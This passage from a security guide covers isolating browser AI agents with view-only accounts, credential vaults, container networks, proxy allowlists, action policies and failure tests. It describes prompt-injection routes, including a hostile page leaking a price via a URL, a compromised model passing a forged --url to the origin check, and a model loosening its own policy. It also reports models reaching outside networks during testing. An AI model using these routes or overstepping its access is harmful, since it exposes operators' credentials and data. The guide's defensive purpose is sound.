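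An operator can combine a fresh profile with a dedicated account, a separate login with only the rights the task needs. Many business portals let a customer add users with limited roles. If the new user can only view and download invoices, the supplier's server will reject any request from that account to change the bank details. This is more reliable than a path rule on the operator's side, and the operator doesn't have to map the website.

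| What the agent uses | With a stolen cookie, an attacker could | With a hijacked action, an attacker could |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bookkeeper's everyday profile | Enter whichever site the cookie belongs to, including her email | Act as her on any site where she is logged in |
| A fresh profile with her usual portal account | Use the whole portal as her until the session ends | Change bank details or send messages on the portal |
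| A fresh profile with a view-only account | Read the invoices until the session ends | Read and download invoices, and perhaps pass on the prices |

The table leaves out allowlists and confirmation requests, which could stop some of these actions. Confidential prices can leak even in the last row, so a limited account doesn't replace the network allowlist.

### Passwords the model never sees

If the user types a password into the chat, the model reads it, and an injection could later ask for it. It may also remain in logs and conversation histories. agent-browser has a login vault that avoids this. The operator saves the password under a name:

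```
printf '%s' "$PORTAL_PASSWORD" | agent-browser auth save portal \
  --url https://portal.supplier.example/login \
  --username invoices-readonly --password-stdin
```

The agent then needs only the command `agent-browser auth login portal`. The program opens the saved address, waits for the login form, fills in both fields and submits them, so the password never enters the model's context.

Some websites show their login form only after a click or a cookie notice, so agent-browser can also fill in the page that is already open. A lookalike page would be most dangerous in this mode, called `--no-navigate`. The program compares the page's scheme, host and port with those of the saved address before it fills in anything, and again before each field. A lookalike domain would fail this check even if the model mistook it for the real one. The program also stops without submitting if the page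 replaces a selected field or moves the focus elsewhere before entry.

The origin check is weaker if the model writes the login command, because a `--url` argument overrides the saved address and becomes the origin that the program checks against. A model compromised by prompt injection could therefore supply the wrong site's address and pass the check. The domain allowlist still applies to the navigation, but it is safer to have a person or a fixed script log in before the model starts, and to deny the model access to the login command.

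The password vault also has to be in the browser's environment, out of reach of the model's shell. agent-browser encrypts saved passwords, but unless the operator supplies a key, it creates one and stores it in the home folder of the user running it. The file permissions keep out other users, but not other programs run by the same user. If the agent runs agent-browser from its own shell, a harmful command could probably read both the vault and the key.

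Companies that already use a password manager can connect it to agent-browser through a plugin, which supplies passwords on request. The operator can require confirmation each time. Plugins run without a sandbox, so a malicious one could do as much damage as any other program on the machine.

Playwright MCP's `--secrets` option looks similar but offers less protection. The operator lists secrets in a file, and the model types a placeholder, which Playwright replaces with the real value. If that value appears as plain text in a tool's response, Playwright removes it before the response reaches the model. Playwright's maintainers call this "a convenience, not a security boundary".

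The design has some gaps that they don't list. Playwright looks for matching plain text, so it could miss a secret that a page shows in an image or encoded. The description also doesn't mention checking the page's origin, so if the model types the placeholder into a form on a lookalike site, that site may receive the real password. An origin allowlist would help with an honest mistake of this kind. Code run through `browser_run_code_unsafe` could probably read the secrets file directly, which is another reason to leave that tool off.

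### Who holds the supplier login?

The bookkeeper should first ask the supplier for a second user who can only view and download invoices. She stores that user's password in a vault inside the browser container, and a fixed script logs in with a fresh profile before the model gets control. The secrets and data are then divided like this:

| Part of the system | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Browser container | The vault, the portal cookie and the open pages |
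| Agent program | The conversation and a placeholder for the model's API key |
| Credential proxy | The real API key |
| Code container | The script and read-only copies of the invoices |
| Program that enters approved amounts | A login for the accounting system |

The Python side receives no password, cookie or API key, so a harmful script would have no login to steal or misuse.

The portal's cookie should stay out of the Python script, even though a script can download a hundred invoices faster than an agent can click on them. Copying it there would put a working login in the code container and require giving that container network access, which would undo most of the separation. If clicking is too slow, a fixed download program in the browser container can use the cookie and put only the PDFs in the shared folder. The program should accept a quarter such as `2026-Q3` from the model, but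 no web address.

If the supplier offers no limited accounts, the bookkeeper has to use her own. The path rules that block messages and account changes then matter much more, because the supplier's server will accept anything her account is allowed to do. She should also have the script log out at the end instead of just closing the browser, since a website may keep accepting a stolen cookie until the server ends the session. If she later suspects a theft, she should ask the supplier to end all active sessions, because changing the password may not end them.

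## How should an operator choose, configure and test a design?

The choice depends mainly on which websites the agent has to visit and who writes their content. A developer who tests her own web application needs one local address, and the bookkeeper needs three hosts. Somebody who wants an agent to compare suppliers across the web can't say in advance which sites it will visit.

| | Testing a local application | Invoices from the portal | Research on the open web |
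| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the pages | Mostly the developer | The supplier and its users | Anyone |
| What the browser can reach | `localhost` | Three named hosts | Any public website |
| What the code can reach | Nothing, or package registries | Nothing | Nothing |
| Logins | Test accounts | A view-only account | None |
| Browser and code | Can share a container | Separate containers | Separate, with the browser in a virtual machine or at a provider |

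### Testing a local web application

Suppose a developer at the bookkeeper's company asks a coding agent to repair a form in an internal web application. The agent changes the code, starts the application and opens it in a browser to test the form. GitHub's Copilot can do this. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025), Copilot comes with Playwright by default and uses it to reproduce bugs and check its changes. It can also add screenshots to the pull request, the page where developers review a proposed change.

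By default, Copilot's Playwright MCP server can open only what runs in the agent's own environment, at `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`, according to GitHub's documentation. This limit matters because Copilot's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers and Copilot uses their tools without asking for approval.

Shell commands have their own allowlist, which is longer than the browser's. GitHub's recommended allowlist is on by default and includes package registries, container registries and operating system repositories, so the agent can install a library but can't open arbitrary websites in the browser. Hostile text could still reach the agent through a package's files or a GitHub issue.

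In GitHub's automated agent workflows, by contrast, the agent runs the built-in browser as a command-line tool from its own shell, according to GitHub's *Playwright*. One `network` setting applies to both the browser and the agent's scripts, and the browser can always reach `localhost`. GitHub chose the command-line version because it uses fewer tokens, needs no extra container and can open a local server directly. This design removes the boundary between the browser and the code, but the loss is small for a local application, because the pages come from the developer's own program and the sandbox needn't contain any real passwords.

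The configuration can be very short:

```yaml
tools:
  playwright:
network: {}
```

The empty `network` setting blocks all external access except the connection to the language model, according to GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*. The workflow therefore has to install the application's dependencies before the agent starts. GitHub also adds instructions to the agent's prompt to bind local servers to `127.0.0.1`, where other machines can't reach them, and not to install packages during the run. A model could fail to follow the second instruction, but it couldn't download a package without external access. GitHub normally keeps its own domains on the allowlist, so the developer should test that the empty setting removes them too.

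A developer who uses Playwright MCP on her own computer can allow a single port:

```
npx @playwright/mcp@latest --isolated --allowed-origins "http://localhost:3000"
```

This catches the model's mistakes, but Playwright's maintainers don't consider the list a security boundary. For a firmer limit, she can run the application and the browser together in a container with `--network none`. The container has no outside connection but keeps its own `localhost`, through which the browser can reach the application but not the other services on her computer.

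She should also fill the application with invented customer records. A copy of the live database would bring into the sandbox real people's details and any text that strangers had typed into the real application.

### The supplier's portal, configured in full

For the invoice task, a technical colleague could describe most of the design in a Docker Compose file, which lists each container and the networks and folders it can use. The image names below stand for containers that the company builds itself.

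```yaml
services:
  proxy:
    image: egress-proxy
    networks: [inside, outside]
  browser:
    image: portal-browser
    networks: [inside]
    environment:
      AGENT_BROWSER_ALLOWED_DOMAINS: "portal.supplier.example,files.supplier.example,cdn.jsdelivr.net"
      AGENT_BROWSER_ACTION_POLICY: "/config/policy.json"
    volumes:
      - ./config:/config:ro
      - ./invoices:/downloads
  code:
    image: invoice-code
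    network_mode: none
    volumes:
      - ./invoices:/in:ro
      - ./results:/out
networks:
  inside:
    internal: true
  outside: {}
```

The `inside` network has no route to the internet, so the browser can only get out through the proxy. If someone forgets to set the proxy address in the browser, pages won't load, which is a safe way to fail. Some older versions of Docker still forwarded DNS lookups from internal networks, so an operator needs to test DNS lookups separately. The agent program runs outside these containers and contacts the language model itself, so the browser's allowlist doesn't need to include the model provider's domain.

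If the proxy is Squid, its rules could be:

```
acl supplier dstdomain portal.supplier.example files.supplier.example cdn.jsdelivr.net
acl https port 443
acl private dst 127.0.0.0/8 10.0.0.0/8 172.16.0.0/12 192.168.0.0/16 169.254.0.0/16
acl private dst ::1 fc00::/7 fe80::/10
http_access deny private
http_access allow supplier https
http_access deny all
```

Both lists contain the same three hosts on purpose. With the browser's list, the model gets a clear error when it tries to visit any other host. The proxy's list still applies if a page takes over the browser.

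The policy file limits what the model can do on those hosts:

```json
{
  "default": "deny",
  "allow": ["snapshot", "click", "scroll", "wait", "get", "download"]
}
```

This is stricter than the restrictive sample from agent-browser's maintainers, which also allows `navigate`. Before the model starts, a fixed script logs in with the view-only account and opens the list of invoices, so the model never has to write an address or type anything. Without `fill`, it can't put the supplier's prices into a message form. agent-browser counts choosing from a menu as filling, so if the portal has a menu for the quarter, the script has to choose the quarter too.

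A policy this strict may also block the login. The script can log in under a looser policy and then switch to the strict one, because a new policy replaces the stored one in agent-browser. But if the model wrote whole command lines, it could use the same feature to loosen its own limits. The agent program should therefore let the model choose only an action and its target, and should add all the options itself.

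Each run should get its own invoice folder, because a page that took over the browser container could delete earlier downloads from any folder the container can write to. Docker can share a folder read-only or with full write access. Anthropic's Cowork has a third mode that lets the agent add and change files but not delete them.

GitHub's workflow system suits this job less well. Its strict mode accepts only GitHub's ready-made bundles of domains, so the bookkeeper's colleague would have to turn it off before adding the portal. The browser and the scripts would then share one allowlist and one sandbox, so a harmful script could contact the portal and probably read the session cookie.

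Operators can still add Playwright MCP to a GitHub workflow as a custom server. GitHub's sample sensibly pins the package to one version and allows only three tools. It also includes `--no-sandbox`, which turns off Chromium's own sandbox. That matters little for a local application, but anyone who copies the sample for outside websites should set up the container so that the sandbox works, then remove the flag.

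### Research on the open web

Now suppose the bookkeeper wants a comparison of packaging suppliers that her company has never used. Nobody can list the right websites in advance, because finding them is the task. The task involves untrusted content and a way to send data out, which are two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so the operator has to remove the third, private data.

The browser therefore starts with an empty profile and no logins, and its environment contains no company files. The request can also contain confidential information. If the bookkeeper writes that she would pay up to 40 cents a box, a hostile page could get the agent to leak this figure by opening a web address that contains it. She should leave the limit out of the request and apply it to the results herself.

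Of the three jobs, browsing needs the strongest boundary because the browser will load pages from people nobody has checked. Playwright's maintainers have warned against using their software to browse untrusted content. An operator who does so anyway should run the browser in a virtual machine or with a hosting provider, leave Chromium's sandbox on and install updates promptly. To help with updates, agent-browser compares the browser's version with Google's release notes and warns the user if newer versions have fixed security flaws. The warning doesn't stop the command, and agent-browser doesn't check cloud browsers.

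The proxy can allow every public website but should still refuse private addresses. An action policy can permit opening, reading and clicking but not typing, uploading or running scripts. The agent can still search by putting the search term in the search engine's URL.

agent-browser can also mark where text from a page begins and ends. The markers include a random value that a page can't predict, so hostile text can't easily imitate the end of the page and pose as the software's own output. The maintainers count this only as an extra layer, since it works only if the model respects the markers.

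The code environment should have no network access. Otherwise, text on a page could lead the model to write a script that downloads more code or contacts addresses the browser's rules would block. The comparison doesn't need a connection, because the script can calculate the price per box from a table of suppliers, quantities and prices that the agent has saved. In GitHub's system, where the browser and scripts share an allowlist, this takes two workflows, one that browses and one with `network: {}` that calculates.

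None of this prevents a seller from publishing a false price, so the bookkeeper should check the cheapest offers herself before ordering.

### One general agent or several specialised ones?

These configurations give each job its own agent, with access only to what that job needs. Vardanyan argues that this is the only safe way to let browser agents work unsupervised. If an agent copies customer data into Salesforce, he would let it reach only Salesforce and the database that holds that data. An agent that researches people on LinkedIn would have no access to email or files. An attacker who injected instructions into one agent could then do only what that agent is allowed to do.

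He describes three types from commercial use:

- Assistant agents summarize pages or guide a user through them. They can't click, type or open tabs, and he thinks most of the safe agents now in use are of this type.
- Research agents can navigate and click but usually type only in search bars. They stay on a set list of domains, and software blocks buttons with words such as "send", "post" or "delete".
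- Data entry agents fill in particular forms, often in a single tab that they can't leave.

The block on certain words is simple and doesn't depend on the model, but it would miss a delete button that shows only a bin icon. Vardanyan notes that many websites leave buttons unlabelled.

He also rejects the usual protections for general agents. Users who see many permission requests start approving them out of habit. A classifier that looks for injections has to read the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker can try to fool both.

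The makers of general browsing agents accept the wider access because they can't predict what their users will need. They add other checks instead, such as Chrome's relevance check on new sites and Anthropic's auto mode.

Some evidence supports this approach. Auto mode stopped nearly every attack in Anthropic's own browser test, and the model behind Chrome's relevance check doesn't read the pages, which partly answers Vardanyan's objection to classifiers. But Anthropic reports that auto mode in Claude Code catches about 83% of actions that overstep the model's task, so roughly one in six still goes ahead. Anthropic's engineers write that model-level protection "will never be 100% effective" and shouldn't stand alone.

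Vardanyan's evidence for specialisation is also limited. He ran a browser agent commercially for a year and reports that it solved 45 of 53 challenges on WebGames, a benchmark of web agents' ability. He doesn't compare how often attacks succeed against specialised and general agents, and his company sells a browser agent. His case rests on the argument that an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have, which is hard to dispute where somebody can write the allowlist.

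Specialisation also has drawbacks, starting with the work of building and maintaining each agent. A request such as "find a cheaper packaging supplier and order samples" needs both a research agent and one that can place orders, and any text they exchange can carry an injection. His research agents also couldn't do the bookkeeper's comparison of unknown suppliers, because they are limited to sites such as LinkedIn and public news.

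The two sides are closer than they sound, because Chrome's origin sets and CELLMATE's policies both turn a general agent into a narrow one for the length of a task. The main difference is that in both systems a model proposes the limits shortly before or during the task, whereas Vardanyan wants developers to fix them in advance. For a quarterly job that involves a login, spending an hour on a fixed list seems clearly worthwhile. For a one-off question that needs no login, limits chosen by a model are probably good enough.

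### What should a person still approve?

Claude Code users' declining attention is more worrying than their 93% approval rate. The high rate doesn't prove they are careless, because most of a coding agent's requests are presumably harmless.

Anthropic responded with a sandbox where the agent can read files and write inside the workspace, but has no network access by default. The agent mostly works there without asking for permission, and such requests fell by 84%. With fewer requests, users should be able to give each one more attention, but the 84% figure doesn't measure whether they do.

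Experienced users let Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic thinks they have stopped checking every step and instead intervene when the agent goes off course. This works only if the user is watching and understands the commands, so it doesn't work for a job that runs overnight with nobody there to interrupt.

Approval therefore works best at a few points where a person can easily judge what they are approving. GitHub has people review Copilot's finished change in the pull request instead of approving each action. The bookkeeper could similarly approve the table of invoices and any addition to the domain list, but not each click.

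The software also needs a default for when nobody answers an approval request. agent-browser refuses an action if no approval arrives within 60 seconds. If the operator has chosen terminal prompts but the program runs without a terminal, as in a scheduled job, it refuses immediately.

### Tests that have to fail

A configuration file shows what the operator intended, but a mistake elsewhere can undo it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached three real organisations from test environments that the company believed were offline. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that a misconfigured test also let one of Meta's models reach an outside service, and that OpenAI disclosed a similar case the same week.

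All three companies worked with the same testing firm, so the cases may stem from one error. Even so, experienced teams had relied on isolation that didn't exist. Anthropic concludes that carefully checking every internet access path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

An operator should test with ordinary scripts rather than by asking the model to misbehave, because if the model refuses, the proxy goes untested. They need their own website on a domain outside the allowlist, and access to its server log. For each type of traffic, they first send a harmless request with the limits off to confirm that it arrives, then repeat it with the limits on. Without the first step, a misspelt address would look like a successful block.

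The server's log is better evidence than an error message, because a browser can withhold the reply from a page's script even after the request has reached the server. Behind AWS's firewall, the log may show a connection attempt but should show no request after it.

| Type of traffic | From the browser | From the code environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unlisted website | Open the address, click a link to it and follow a redirect from an allowed host | Request it with and without the proxy setting |
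| Content within a page | Load an image, a script and a background request | Not applicable |
| Other browser channels | Try a popup, WebSocket, EventSource, `sendBeacon`, a worker and WebRTC | Not applicable |
| Other protocols | Try a web page on an unusual port | Try plain TCP and UDP connections |
| DNS | Look up a new subdomain of the test domain | Do the same |
| Numerical addresses | Open the test server by its IP address | Do the same |
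| Private addresses | Open a harmless test page on the office network | Do the same |
| The other environment | Try the code environment's ports | Try Playwright's port and the browser's debugging port |

Every attempt should fail. For the DNS test, the operator has to check the log of the test domain's DNS server, because a lookup can carry data even if no connection follows. In the bookkeeper's design, the code container should also fail to reach the three allowed hosts. In the research design, the browser should reach public websites, so only the tests of private addresses, other protocols and the other environment apply to it.

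The operator also has to run the real task once with all the limits on. A domain missing from the allowlist may produce an empty page instead of an error, so the operator should compare the number of invoices the agent finds with the number a person sees on the portal.

### Refusal by default

Some limits work until a file goes missing or a program restarts. An operator can cause these faults on purpose and check that the agent stops.

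A good first test is an empty allowlist, which software can read as "allow nothing" or "no limits". agent-browser now rejects an empty list, even one containing only a comma, and refuses to load a configuration file in which the list has an unusable value. But if the operator leaves the option out, the browser runs without restrictions. A misspelt variable name would probably have the same effect, so checking the configuration file isn't enough.

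Next, the operator can kill agent-browser in the middle of a session and send another command. The program saves the allowlist, the action policy and the list of actions that need approval in a file for each session, and reapplies them after a crash. It won't start if the file is damaged or other users can open it. Closing the session normally deletes the file, so the next session has to get its limits from somewhere else, such as the container's environment variables in the bookkeeper's design.

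The operator should stop the proxy too. Pages should then fail to load rather than load over a direct connection. Some products can run commands without their sandbox, as Claude Code does by default when the sandbox is unavailable. With these products, the operator should make the sandbox unavailable and confirm that the agent refuses to continue.

The agent also shouldn't be able to attach to a browser that is already running. agent-browser prevents this when an allowlist is set, but Playwright's command-line tool can connect to the user's existing tabs with `attach --extension`. The operator should prevent the model from running that command.

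Playwright combines settings from the command line, environment variables and configuration files, so one source can override another unnoticed. According to Playwright, the command `playwright-cli config-print` shows the final settings. Its output is worth checking for hosts that bypass the proxy and scripts that run when the browser starts.

Settings can also come from a project folder that somebody else wrote. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust anything. In one case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. It now waits until the user has agreed before reading them. agent-browser ignores most settings in a configuration file it finds in the current folder, including any that would change its policies. An operator can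 test this by putting a harmless policy change in a project and checking that it has no effect.

Shared folders need a similar test. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside an allowed folder can lead outside it. Anthropic warns that software has to work out where the link leads before deciding whether to allow access. The operator can put a link in the allowed folder that points to a harmless file outside it, then check that the agent can't open that file through the link.

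### Reading the refusals

A good log records the blocked address, the time and the program that made the request. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible, so the reviewer also sees what was blocked. In GitHub's workflow system, the `gh aw logs` command lists the blocked domains and the number of requests to each.

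That command also suggests which bundle of domains to add. This helps when an installation has failed, but a blocked request can also be the first sign of an injection, so the bookkeeper's colleague should find out what caused each request before allowing it. If they added every refused domain, the list would eventually block very little. Most of the blocked requests from the supplier's portal will probably be to advertising and analytics domains, which the colleague can leave blocked. The code container has no reason to contact anything, so they should investigate even one attempted connection.

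The operator needs to repeat the tests after each update, because a new version can change the defaults or the way the browser runs, as GitHub's move to the command-line tool did. Pinning versions lets the operator choose when to update, but they still have to install security fixes promptly, so it helps to automate the tests.
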